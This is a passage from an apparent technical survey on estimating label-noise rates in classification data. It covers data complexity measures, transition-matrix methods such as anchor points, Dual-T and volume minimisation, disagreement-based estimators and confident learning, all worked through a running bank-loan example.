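If neighbours always share a true class, d is zero and N3 is 2η(1 − η). N3 is then 0.18 at a noise rate of 10%, 0.32 at 20% and 0.48 at 40%. The value at 20% equals the error of the memorising learner in the previous section when tested on fresh data with noisy labels. N3 levels off as it approaches its maximum of 0.5, so raising the noise rate from 0% to 10% adds 0.18, but raising it from 40% to 50% adds only 0.02.

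Similar formulas hold for some of the other measures. For two equally large classes, symmetric noise does not change a feature's total scatter, but it shrinks the distance between the class averages by a factor of 1 − 2η. The scatter between classes is proportional to the square of that distance, so if F1 is the clean value, the noisy value with enough data is 1 − (1 − 2η)²(1 − F1). L2 follows the formula for noisy error from the previous section, as long as the SVM's boundary is the same as it would be on clean data. The table compares the measures for two classes so far apart that all four values are about zero without noise. For N1, it assumes that every example has two links in the tree, as most of the ten applicants do.

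| Noise rate | N3 | N1 | L2 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

L2 would equal the noise rate here, without saturating, if the SVM did not fit the noisy labels, but it trains on them and may fit them. With 100 features and 100 examples, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the classes whatever the labels are, so L2 can be zero even if half the labels are wrong. Ho warns that for this reason L2 may severely underestimate the true error on a small training set. N3 avoids the problem because no example can be its own neighbour.

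Saturation also makes high noise rates harder to measure. With 1,000 examples and d = 0, the standard error of N3 is about 0.012 at a noise rate of 10% and 0.016 at 40%. The noise rate inferred from N3 is then uncertain by about 0.8 percentage points at 10% noise and 4 points at 40%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because neighbouring pairs share examples. More classes reduce this problem. With k classes and d = 0, N3 is 1 − (1 − η)² − η²/(k − 1), where η is the noise rate. For ten classes, N3 is 0.36 at 20% noise and 0.62 at 40%, and the curve does not level off until 90%.

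### Natural overlap looks like noise

The two-class formula for N3 can be rearranged to give the noise rate:

η = ½ × (1 − √((1 − 2·N3)/(1 − 2d)))

This works only if d is known. Suppose that 10% of the bank's labels are wrong and that one applicant in ten truly differs in class from the nearest neighbour, so d = 0.10. N3 is then 0.18 + 0.64 × 0.10 = 0.244. An analyst who assumes that neighbours always share a class sets d to zero and estimates 14% noise. The same N3 could come from 5% noise with d = 0.18, or from a file with no wrong labels and d = 0.244. Under symmetric noise, setting d = 0 gives the highest noise rate that fits the data, apart from sampling error. N3 alone gives no lower limit, because natural overlap between the classes could explain all of it.

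Measuring the same features more accurately does not remove this ambiguity. In a group of applicants with identical files, 5% might turn out differently from the rest because of something the bank never recorded, such as an illness. Two applicants drawn at random from this group have different true outcomes with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The faulty import script produces the same rate of disagreement in a group that all belongs to one class. No measure computed only from the inputs and the recorded labels can tell the two groups apart.

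The calculation can also be too low, because real errors are rarely symmetric. The bank's other sources of error show how large the effect is, if neighbours always share a true class:

- For the entry form, N3 is about 0.084, compared with 0.095 for the script, and the calculation gives a noise rate of 4.4% instead of 5%.
- For the annotators, who err only on the borderline files, N3 is 0.125 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06 if those files are one another's nearest neighbours. The calculation gives 3.1%.

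N3 counts only the points whose label differs from their nearest neighbor's, so wrong labels that lie close together and match one another raise it little. The loan applicant who relabels the 50 files most like his own would raise N3 even less.

### Experiments on real datasets

Ho and Basu tested their measures on problems of known difficulty. As Ho describes it, they took 844 two-class problems from 14 public datasets, 452 of them linearly separable, and added 100 artificial problems with 2,000 points each and completely random labels. Random labels in two equal classes are equivalent to 50% symmetric noise, so the artificial problems show what values each measure takes at that noise level. F1, F2, F3, L2 and L3 did especially well at distinguishing the linearly separable problems from the random ones. No measure fully separated all three groups.

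The more important finding for estimating noise is that the real problems covered a large part of the range of almost every measure, even though no one had added noise to them. A middling N3 is therefore quite normal for a dataset whose classes overlap. The measures are also partly redundant. N1 and N3 had a correlation of 0.96 across the problems, so computing both adds little, but F1 was almost unrelated to all the others. Very small datasets gave misleading values. With one example in each class, the nearest neighbour always belongs to the other class, so N3 is 1 however simple the problem is.

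In *Effect of label noise in the complexity of classification problems*, Garcia, de Carvalho and Lorena (2015) added label noise at several levels and tracked geometric, statistical and structural measures of the data, some of which responded more strongly than others. According to Lorena and colleagues, N1 rose with the noise in that study, as it had in an earlier one. Their survey also takes its three network measures from the 2015 work, as the best ones for complexity caused by label noise: density, the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of an example are also linked, and the hub score, which measures how well connected an example's neighbours are. These measures correlated only weakly with Ho and Basu's, so they may add information that N1 and N3 lack.

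The 2015 paper also used two of the most sensitive measures to build a noise filter, which removes suspect examples. The filter did poorly in a larger comparison from Garcia's doctoral thesis, which Garcia, Lorena and de Carvalho report in *Noise detection in classification problems*. They flipped 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels in 90 benchmark datasets, making ten noisy copies at each rate. They ran six filters on the resulting 3,600 datasets and scored each filter on how well it picked out the flipped examples. The filter built from network measures was among the three worst overall and came last at intermediate noise rates.

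A measure can respond strongly to noise and still be bad at finding the wrong labels. When the applicant at 12% was mislabelled, three of the ten applicants had labels that differed from their nearest neighbours' labels, but two of those three were labelled correctly. In general, if neighbours share a true class and the noise is symmetric, a disagreement means that one of the two labels is wrong, and it is equally likely to be either. Half of the examples that N3 counts are therefore mislabelled, whatever the noise rate, and a filter that removed them all would discard one correctly labelled example for each mislabelled one.

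Tree-based methods have a related weakness. *A new classification method based on Minimum Spanning Trees* (2026) describes a classifier that is especially sensitive to mislabelled points. The paper makes it more robust by averaging its results over many subsamples of the data, so a wrong label can affect only the subsamples that include it.

In the thesis, a filter based on random forests did best at low noise rates, and an ensemble with member classifiers selected to suit the dataset did best at high rates. Knowing the noise rate would therefore help a user choose a filter, but complexity measures alone don't provide it.

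### Predicting whether a filter will help

Complexity measures have had more success at predicting whether filtering is worthwhile. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2013), in *Predicting noise filtering efficacy with data complexity measures for nearest neighbor classification*, built 200 two-class problems from 34 public datasets and made versions of each with 0%, 5%, 10% and 15% noise, for 800 datasets in all. They added noise to the features, replacing the chosen share of each feature's values with random ones, and left the labels unchanged. Their results therefore apply to label noise only by analogy.

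They ran eight filters on every dataset and recorded whether each filter significantly improved a nearest-neighbour classifier. They then trained a decision tree to predict whether a filter would help from 11 complexity measures. Its test score averaged 0.83 over the eight filters. The average was 0.84 with only F2, N2, F3 and T1 (which counts the spheres needed to cover the classes), and 0.74 with F2 alone.

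N1 and N3 were among the least useful measures for this purpose, even though N3 is the error of the classifier that the filters were meant to improve. Sáez and colleagues explain that a high nearest-neighbour error can come from isolated noisy examples, from heavy overlap between the classes, or from classes that lie close together without overlapping. A filter is likely to help in the first case, but in the other two it may delete important parts of the data. The formula for N3 has the same ambiguity between η and d.

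Sáez and colleagues derived their rules from one filter and checked them on the other seven. The most widely applicable rule is to filter when F2 is above about 0.44 and T1 is at most about 0.985. It covered between 34% and 43% of the datasets and was right in at least 94% of those cases.

The score of 0.83 may be too high, because the 800 datasets contain four versions of each problem, and ordinary cross-validation can put one version in the training data and another in the test data. A stricter test used 300 two-class problems with up to 25% noise, made from ten new source datasets. Following the rules meant filtering in 56% of cases and gave significantly better results than always filtering, for all eight filters. This is good evidence that complexity measures can guide the decision whether to filter new data, but it doesn't show that they can estimate the amount of noise.

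### Learning the noise rate from other datasets

One could try to estimate a new dataset's noise rate by regression. An analyst would collect many datasets with trusted labels, flip a known share of labels in each, compute a dozen complexity measures for every noisy copy, and fit a model that predicts the share from the measures. Sáez and colleagues instead built a tree that predicts whether a filter helps, and the regression models in the thesis predict how well each filter will find the flipped labels.

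The regression would be trained on public datasets that already contain wrong labels, and the thesis names these unknown errors as its main limitation. The share of labels that the analyst flips is therefore lower than the true noise rate, so the regression would learn to underestimate the noise.

A bigger problem arises when the new dataset is unlike the training collection. Suppose the true labels of nearest neighbours differ in 2% of cases in every training dataset, but in 18% of cases in the new dataset. If the new dataset has no wrong labels, its N3 is 0.18. In the training collection, that value went with a noise rate of about 9%, so the model's estimate is about 9% when the true rate is zero. Cross-validation within the collection would not reveal the error.

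Adding more measures helps only if noise and overlap affect them differently, and often they do not. For balanced classes, symmetric noise multiplies both 1 − 2·N3 and 1 − F1 by (1 − 2η)², so their ratio is the same at every noise rate and can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. Each extra measure also has an unknown clean value, which the regression has to infer from what was typical of the training collection. Estimators that compare several neighbours at once, or use a model's predicted probabilities, avoid this problem by making explicit assumptions about the classes.

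N3 also depends on the choice of features, because distance decides which examples count as neighbours. Two photographs of different animals against the same background may have similar pixels, which makes d large. A neural network trained on other images can turn each photograph into a list of numbers that reflects what it shows, and N3 computed on those numbers should contain less natural overlap. Training the network on the suspect labels is riskier, because if it memorises the wrong ones, it may place a mislabelled example next to others with the same recorded label, which lowers N3.

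Complexity measures are safest for comparing similar batches from one source. If the bank checked last year's applications carefully and found an N3 of 0.10, it can use that as d for this year's. An N3 of 0.244 then points to a noise rate of 10%, provided that the errors are symmetric and the mix of applicants has not changed. A recession could change the mix and raise N3 even if every label were correct, so the bank should still recheck a random sample of this year's files. Counting the wrong labels in that sample estimates the noise rate directly, so the bank can use a rise in N3 mainly to decide when the check is worth doing.

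## How is the noise rate estimated from predicted class probabilities?

N3 gives one number for the whole file, which is not enough to distinguish wrong labels from classes that really overlap. A classifier trained on the file gives more detail by predicting, for each application, how likely the recorded label is to be "good" or "bad". These probabilities are called the noisy posterior because they describe the labels as recorded, including the errors. If even the safest applicants have a 10% chance of a "bad" label, the bank may be mislabelling 10% of its good risks. It may also be that one in ten of those applicants really is a bad risk, and every estimator in this family needs an assumption to rule that out.

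### Three explanations for the same labels

Take a second bank with equal numbers of good and bad risks. Its clerks mislabel 10% of the good risks and 30% of the bad ones, so T has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), and the noise rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 20%. If an applicant's true chance of being a good risk is p, the chance of a "good" label is

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

The noisy posterior therefore runs from 0.3, for applicants who are certainly bad risks, to 0.9, for applicants who are certainly good ones. The bank sees that range but knows neither T nor p, and several combinations produce it:

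| Good risks mislabelled | Bad risks mislabelled | Applicants' true chance of being a good risk | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% to 90% | 0% |
| 5% | 15% | 19% to 94% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% to 100% | 20% |

All three rows predict the same recorded labels for every applicant, so more data of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Statisticians would call the noise rate non-identifiable. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) concludes that this is true of noise rates in general, unless one adds assumptions about the structure of the data. If each class keeps its correct label more than half the time, the second bank's noise rate could be anything from zero to 20%.

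Most estimators settle the question with three assumptions:

- The flip probability depends only on the true class. Otherwise every applicant could have a different T.
- T is diagonally dominant, meaning that each class keeps its own label more often than it receives any other. Without this, the bank could swap the names of the classes and conclude that 80% of its labels are wrong.
- Each class has an anchor point, an example that belongs to it with probability one. Only the last row of the table satisfies this.

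The recorded labels cannot show whether anchor points exist, because all three rows fit them equally well. Judging that requires knowledge of the subject. Anchor points are more plausible for handwritten digits, where some images are unmistakably sevens, than for loan applicants, since any applicant might fall ill and fail to repay.

### From the most confident examples to a noise rate

The anchor-point method has five steps:

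1. Train a classifier on the recorded labels and take its predicted probabilities as the noisy posterior.
2. For each class, find the example with the highest predicted probability of that label and treat it as the anchor point.
3. Copy that example's predicted probabilities into the class's row of T.
4. Work out how common each true class is. The recorded class frequencies are the true ones multiplied by T, which gives a set of linear equations to solve. *DELTA* (2025), a method for training generative models on unreliable labels, recovers the class frequencies in this way.
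5. Average the error probabilities 1 − T(i,i) over the classes, weighted by the true frequencies.

At the second bank, the safest applicant has the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the riskiest has (0.3, 0.7), and these are the two rows of T. In the file, 60% of applicants are recorded as good, so the true share of good risks, π, satisfies 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.6. This gives π = 0.5 and a noise rate of 20%. Skipping step 4 and using the recorded shares of 60% and 40% as weights would give 18%.

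If the safest applicant has only a 95% probability of being a good risk, the chance of a "good" label is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87, so the bank estimates a flip rate of 13% for good risks instead of 10%. If the riskiest applicant likewise has only a 95% probability of being a bad risk, the bank estimates a flip rate of 33% for bad risks instead of 30%, and the estimated noise rate is 23%. If every label were correct, the same two applicants would still produce an estimate of 5%.

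*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives the general form of this bias. The method returns the true T multiplied by a second matrix, which holds the true class probabilities of the chosen examples. The second matrix leaves T unchanged if the examples are real anchor points. Otherwise, the estimate includes part of the natural overlap between classes as noise.

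The paper's remedy, T-Revision, starts from the anchor-point estimate of T and learns a correction to it while training the classifier. To show that anchor points matter, the experimenters removed the 20% of images in each CIFAR class with the highest class probabilities before they added noise. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels flipped, this lowered the accuracy of a classifier using the anchor-point estimate from 44.0% to 39.3%. But three methods that do not learn T also lost 1.3 to 5.2 points, so much of the drop may come from training on fewer and harder images.

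### The link to mixture proportion estimation

Statisticians had already studied the two-class problem in another form, called mixture proportion estimation. They have one sample from a mixture of two populations and another sample from only one of them, and they estimate what share of the mixture comes from that one population.

The second bank's "good" pile, the applications recorded as good, is a mixture of 75% good risks and 25% bad risks. Its "bad" pile is a mixture of 12.5% good risks and 87.5% bad risks. The bank can't see these percentages, but it can compare how common each kind of applicant is in the two piles. Applicants who are certainly bad risks are 2/7 as common in the "good" pile as in the "bad" pile (0.25/0.875). No other kind of applicant has a lower ratio, so at most 2/7 of the "good" pile can be a copy of the "bad" pile. By the same reasoning, at most 1/6 of the "bad"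 pile can be a copy of the "good" pile (0.125/0.75).

Let α be the share of wrong labels in the "good" pile and β the share in the "bad" pile. The two ratios give α = (2/7)(1 − β) and β = (1/6)(1 − α), so α = 25% and β = 12.5%. The noise rate is the average of α and β weighted by pile size, which is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 20%, as before.

This route needs no classifier, but it still assumes anchor points, because the lowest ratio is correct only if some applicants are certainly bad risks. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* explains that T can be identified under a weaker condition, irreducibility, which allows examples to come arbitrarily close to certainty without reaching it. However, the estimate converges faster as the data grow if there are real anchor points.

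Mixture proportion estimation is also useful when someone collected the two piles separately, so their sizes do not show how common each label is among applicants. Methods that treat the file as one random sample may fail in that case.

### Overconfident networks

Imperfect anchor points make the estimated noise rate too high, but neural networks often make it too low. At the second bank, every true noisy posterior lies between 0.3 and 0.9. A network trained on the recorded labels can predict probabilities outside this range, and if it starts to memorise individual labels, it will give some applicants a probability close to one. The anchor-point method then selects those applicants because their predicted probabilities are the highest, and the estimated noise rate is close to zero.

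Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, showed that a small network trained on three artificial classes was much more overconfident when it learned from noisy labels than from clean ones. *Dual T* (2020) suggests that this happens because a network overfits when it tries to fit chance events. An applicant's file is related to his true class in a regular way, but chance determines which label is recorded for that class.

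Using the example at, say, the 97th percentile instead of the highest avoids the most extreme predictions. Patrini and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in 2017, but kept the maximum for CIFAR-100. *Dual T* argues that choosing the percentile requires clean data or prior knowledge, which a bank in this position does not have. The two biases can also cancel each other, so a plausible estimate doesn't show that either the anchor points or the probabilities were good.

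### Dual-T

The Dual-T estimator replaces part of the probability estimate with counting. It estimates T as the product of two matrices. The first holds the network's predicted probabilities at the anchor points, as in the ordinary method. The second comes from grouping all the examples by the class to which the network assigns the highest probability, then counting how many in each group carry each recorded label.

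Suppose that every applicant at the second bank is a clear case and that an overconfident network gives the anchor points the rows (0.98, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.95). The anchor-point method would give a noise rate of about 3%. Suppose also that the network still predicts the right class for everyone, and that 90% of the applicants it classifies as good and 30% of those it classifies as bad have a "good" label. Multiplying the anchor-point matrix by the matrix of these label frequencies gives flip rates of 11.2% for good applicants and 33% for bad ones, and a noise rate of about 22%.

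The correction assumes that, once the network's predicted class is known, the true class gives no further information about the recorded label. This assumption fails badly when the network is perfectly calibrated. Both matrices then equal T, so their product counts the noise twice and the estimate is 37%. The theorem in *Dual T* excludes this case by assuming that the error in the predicted probabilities is at least as large as the errors from counting and from the mismatch between predicted and recorded labels. Dual-T therefore corrects for overconfidence but isn't a better estimator in general. Counting doesn't help either if the network has memorised the file, since its predictions then match the recorded labels. The experiments in *Dual T* used the version of the network that did best on a held-out 20% of the examples.

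On artificial data with two classes, Dual-T's total error across the entries of T was below 0.1 when it had the full training set. Its error was also smaller than the anchor-point method's on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it could do worse with small samples, because there were too few images of each class to count. Dual-T still needs anchor points, and if the experimenter has to find them in noisy data, a bad choice causes the same error as before.

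### Volume minimisation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, removed the need for anchor points by using the shape of the noisy posterior. With three classes, each example's three probabilities can be drawn as a point inside a triangle. The rows of T form the corners of a smaller triangle that contains every noisy posterior. Many triangles would enclose these points, and Li and colleagues choose the smallest. Their system, VolMinNet, trains a network that predicts the true class together with a matrix that turns those predictions into recorded labels, and it penalizes the volume that the matrix encloses.

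The method finds the right T if the true class probabilities are "sufficiently scattered". For three classes, this means roughly that the examples spread far enough to surround the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of all possible class probabilities. Six kinds of example are enough, one for each way of assigning probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 to the three classes. In this case, no example is more than 70% likely to belong to any class, but the method still needs examples that definitely do not belong to a particular class.

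This helps only with more than two classes, as Li and colleagues prove. With two, the triangle becomes an interval, and the smallest interval that covers the second bank's posteriors runs from 0.3 to 0.9. If the safest applicant's class is only 95% certain, the interval ends at 0.87, the same biased value that the anchor-point method gives.

On CIFAR-100 with 45% pairwise flips, VolMinNet had an estimation error of about 0.25, against about 0.75 for the other methods tested. Li and colleagues calculate this figure by dividing the summed errors by the sum of T's entries, so an estimate of no noise would score 0.90.

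They also removed the 10% of images with the highest class probabilities from each class. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pairwise flips, VolMinNet's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84.5%. Three methods that do not learn T lost between 2.9 and 3.9 points, so the harder data could account for nearly all of VolMinNet's 4-point loss. Dual-T lost 11 points, and a classifier using the anchor-point estimate lost 24, although its results varied widely between runs. This is better evidence than the T-Revision experiment that anchor points matter.

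### Total-variation regularisation

Zhang and colleagues approach the problem through the true class probabilities instead of the transition matrix. Noise makes examples look more alike, which can be measured by the total variation distance between their class probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences). At the second bank, someone who is certainly a good risk has a 0.9 probability of being labeled "good", and someone who is certainly a bad risk has a 0.3 probability. Noise has therefore reduced the distance between them from 1 to 0.6. No transition matrix can increase this distance.

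The method therefore looks for true class probabilities that explain the recorded labels and are as far apart as possible. It trains a network and a matrix together, as VolMinNet does, and rewards large distances between the network's predictions for random pairs of examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true T if the data contain an anchor point for each class, even if no one knows which examples those are. The network never estimates the noisy posterior directly, so it can't give a recorded label a higher probability than the matrix allows.

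In the earlier table, the distance between the safest and the riskiest applicant is 0.6 in the first row, 0.75 in the second and 1 in the third. Total-variation regularisation chooses the third row because it has the largest distance. Volume minimisation also chooses the third row because it has the shortest interval, with a length of 0.6 compared with 1 and 0.8 for the first two. With two classes, both methods pick the highest noise rate that fits the data. They would therefore still estimate 20% noise if the bank's labels were all correct and its safest applicants had a 10% chance of being bad risks.

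### How large the errors are

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on images after adding known noise to the labels. For each class, they measured the total variation distance between the true and estimated rows of T, then averaged over the classes. All the classes are the same size, so the error in the noise rate can't be larger than this average. The table gives averages over ten trials, multiplied by 100. The top row, added for comparison, is the score of a method that always reports zero noise.

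| Method | CIFAR-10, no added noise | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% pairwise | CIFAR-100, no added noise | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Anchor points | 0.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| T-Revision | 0.0 | 43.1 | 39.1 | 0.5 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| Dual-T | 0.8 | 3.0 | 19.4 | 3.1 | 17.1 | 33.3 |
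| Total variation, T by gradient | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 13.1 | 37.8 |
| Total variation, T by counting | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 29.5 |

The anchor-point method did little better than reporting zero noise every time, so its perfect score on the images without added noise is not evidence that it works. The obvious explanation is that the predicted class probabilities are overconfident. T-Revision starts from the same bad estimate and hardly improves on it in most columns.

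One version of total-variation regularisation updates T by gradient steps, like the network's weights, and the other updates it from a running count of how often each predicted class occurs with each recorded label. The counting version estimated about 8% noise on CIFAR-10 and 22% on CIFAR-100 when no noise had been added to either dataset. It probably counted some of the network's mistakes as wrong labels. Any method that compares predictions with labels, including confident learning, has this risk.

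No method did well on CIFAR-100 with pairwise flips. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and didn't include VolMinNet. Their measure is half the one Li and colleagues used, so VolMinNet's 0.25 corresponds to 12.5 in this table, but that result came from a different noise rate and network.

All of these scores come from artificial class-conditional noise, the kind the methods assume. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with real-world labels, Zhang and colleagues could report only the classifier's accuracy because they had no true T to compare with. Li and colleagues mention that about 50,000 of the images have both a clean and a noisy label, so it may be possible to calculate T from those pairs and check the estimates against it.

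### Estimation in 2025 and 2026

The noisy posterior, which Li and colleagues called the bottleneck of their own method in 2021, is still a problem in recent work. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* points out that methods that no longer search for anchor points still depend on accurate probabilities for individual examples, and that a bad estimate at a single point can cause a large error in T. It proposes one-sided selective classification instead, in which a classifier predicts one class for some inputs and abstains on the rest. Working with a group of examples reduces the dependence on any single point. If the second bank could pick out 400 applicants who are almost certainly good risks, it could count their "bad" labels and estimate the 10% flip rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

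*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) also avoids anchor points. It trains a model on a subset of examples that look clean, then uses the model's predictions in place of the missing true labels to estimate T. The estimate depends on which examples are selected. If they were mainly easy ones, the model would be weak on hard examples, and its mistakes there would again count as label noise.

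*DELTA* still uses volume minimisation to estimate T. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), VolMinNet's estimation error grew sharply once symmetric noise exceeded 50%, even on a dataset with balanced classes. With ten classes, the true label is still the most common one at that rate, so the labels in principle still contain the information needed to estimate T. Methods based on a transition matrix also did much worse in the benchmark when the noise depended on the individual image.

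### When no single T exists

The first bank's annotators mislabel 5% of files overall, but they err only on borderline files, so no single T describes every file. The anchor-point method estimates a noise rate of zero because it uses the most confident examples, which are clear files with correct labels. Volume minimisation and total-variation regularisation also estimate zero, because the noisy posterior ranges from 0 to 1 and only a noise-free T allows that range.

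Giving every input x its own matrix T(x) is the obvious fix, but it makes the identification problem worse. Each applicant has only one set of label probabilities, which countless combinations of a matrix and a true class probability could produce. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) applies the usual requirement to each input separately, so the two flip rates must sum to less than one for every input. The annotators meet this requirement even on borderline files, where both rates are 0.4. A bank that made no errors would also meet it, so the requirement can't determine the noise rate by itself.

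*MIND* (2026) restricts T(x) to a mixture of a few matrices, one for each type of error. Its theorem assumes that each type has a region of inputs where only that type occurs. For the annotators, the clear files could form one region and the borderline files another. Within a region the noise is class-conditional, so separating it from real overlap between the classes still requires an assumption about them, such as that the region contains anchor points. That assumption is hard to defend for borderline files, because nobody can be sure of their class.

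These methods miss some attacks for the same reason. The self-employed applicant relabels only the 50 bad risks most like himself. The clearest of the other 150 are still almost certain to be labeled "bad", so all these class-conditional methods would estimate a noise rate close to zero, as they do for the annotators.

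## How is the noise rate estimated from disagreements?

The bank compares each recorded label with something else, such as a classifier's prediction or the label of a similar applicant, and counts how often the two conflict. This is cruder than an estimate based on a network's exact probabilities, but less vulnerable to errors from an overconfident network. A conflict may mean that the label is wrong, the prediction is wrong, or the applicant is a real exception, so each estimator needs an assumption about how common these causes are.

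### The lowest disagreement of any classifier

Under symmetric noise with two classes, the noisy error η + (1 − 2η)e is never below η, so every classifier gives an upper limit on the noise rate, and the best classifier gives the tightest one. If the bank's best classifier disagrees with 12% of the labels on fresh applications, at most 12% of the labels are wrong, apart from sampling error. If the classifier misjudges 5% of applicants, the noise rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.9 = 7.8%, but the bank would need correct labels to measure that 5%. The applications have to be fresh because the classifier may have memorised its training labels.

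The limit also holds for the entry form and the annotators, since it only requires that no applicant's label is more likely to be wrong than right. The limit fails for the self-employed applicant. If his 50 files form a recognisable group, a classifier that labels the whole group good agrees with all 50 false labels, so its disagreement with the labels can be close to zero even though 5% of them are wrong.

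Diochnos describes a procedure by Angluin and Laird that finds a guaranteed limit for symmetric noise, provided that the true rule is on a finite list of classifiers. It works in rounds, numbered r = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Guess that η is at most 1/2 − 1/2^(r+1), which is 25% in the first round, 37.5% in the second and 43.75% in the third.
2. Draw at least 2^(2r+3) × ln(2^(r+1)|H|/δ) fresh examples, where |H| is the number of classifiers on the list and δ is the acceptable chance of failure.
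3. Find the lowest disagreement of any classifier on the list.
4. Accept the guess if the lowest disagreement is more than 1/2^(r+2) below it. Otherwise, start the next round.

For 1,000 classifiers and a 5% chance of failure, the first round needs 362 examples and the second needs 1,534. The procedure accepts the first guess, a limit of 25%, if the lowest disagreement is below 12.5%. It accepts the second guess, a limit of 37.5%, if the lowest disagreement is below 31.25%. It would normally stop after one round if the true noise rate is 5%, and after two rounds if it is 20%.

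Those limits are too loose to use as estimates. They are meant to replace the unknown η in the formula for how many examples a learner needs. The limit is at least a quarter as far from one half as η is, so a learner that uses the limit needs at most 16 times as many examples as one that knows η. To estimate the noise rate, the bank should use the lowest disagreement, if it can find the best classifier in a reasonable time.

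### Cross-validation with a network that memorises

In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) split a dataset at random into two halves and train a large network on one half, where it memorises the false labels. They then measure how often its predictions match the recorded labels in the other half.

They assume that the network reproduces the noise it was trained on. If 2% of the sevens in the training half carry the label "one", the network will also classify 2% of unseen sevens as ones. This would happen if it in effect copied the label of a similar training example. A prediction then matches a recorded label when both are right, or when both are wrong in the same way. With k classes and symmetric noise,

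accuracy = (1 − η)² + η²/(k − 1)

If classes do not overlap and labels flip uniformly at random, the expected leave-one-out accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier (one minus N3) is (1 − η)² + η²/(K − 1), where η is the noise rate and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and an accuracy of 65%, this becomes (10/9)η² − 2η + 0.35 = 0, whose only root below one is η = 19.6%. For pairwise flips, the last term of the accuracy formula is η² instead, and the same accuracy gives 22.6%.

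The estimate depends heavily on the memorisation assumption. A network that ignored the false labels and always predicted the true class would have an accuracy of 1 − η, so an accuracy of 65% would mean 35% noise. At 20% noise, its accuracy would be 80%, and the formula would estimate only 10.6% noise. Ordinary mistakes raise the estimate. If a network got 90% of perfectly clean labels right, the formula would estimate 5.1% noise.

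Chen and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise. They used a 110-layer network to make sure it could memorise the labels, and its accuracy followed the formula closely across a range of noise rates. At 70% symmetric noise, the network confused the classes about as often as the transition matrix predicted, even though it matched only 58% of its training labels, probably because the training program kept shifting and mirroring the images. The formula can therefore hold even when training accuracy is low.

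The estimates in the cleaning method, however, came from a 32-layer network trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 200. This network reportedly overfitted less, so the formula should underestimate the noise rate. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents the formula as a way to avoid collecting clean validation labels. But the user still has to know how far the network copies false labels onto unseen examples, which is hard to check without clean labels.

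### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, count only those conflicts in which the model is fairly sure of another class. Their method has five steps:

1. Use cross-validation to get predicted probabilities for every example from a model that did not train on it.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the examples recorded in it.
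3. Assign each example to the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several, choose the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, leave the example out.
4. Count the examples for each combination of recorded and assigned class. This table is the confident joint.
5. Scale each row of the table up to the number of examples that carry that label, then divide by the size of the dataset. This is the calibration step.

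The thresholds correct for a model that is overconfident about one class, because its high probabilities also raise that class's threshold.

The second bank mislabels 10% of good risks and 30% of bad ones. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants, all of them clear cases. Its 600 files labelled "good" contain 450 good risks, each with a 0.9 probability of that label, and 150 bad risks with a probability of 0.3. Their average is 0.75, which is the threshold for "good". The threshold for "bad" is 0.625 by the same calculation. With exact probabilities, every good risk reaches only the first threshold and every bad risk only the second, so the method finds all the errors. A real model's probabilities vary, and some applicants will reach neither threshold. The counts might be:

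| Recorded label | Assigned to good | Assigned to bad | Left out | Good after scaling | Bad after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (600 files) | 360 | 120 | 120 | 450 | 150 |
| Bad (400 files) | 30 | 210 | 160 | 50 | 350 |

The scaled table has 150 + 50 = 200 conflicts, so the estimated noise rate is 20%. The columns show that 50 of the 500 estimated good risks are labelled "bad", a flip rate of 10%, and 150 of the 500 estimated bad risks are labelled "good", a flip rate of 30%. Without calibration, the bank would have counted 150 conflicts and estimated a noise rate of 15%. Calibration works here because the files left out of each row have the same mix of classes as the files counted in it. If the model left out mainly mislabelled files, the estimate would be too low.

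Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat wrong, as long as no example lands on the wrong side of a threshold. Applicants who are genuine exceptions break this condition. For example, an applicant who defaulted despite a spotless file will probably be assigned to "good", and the method will count his correct label as an error.

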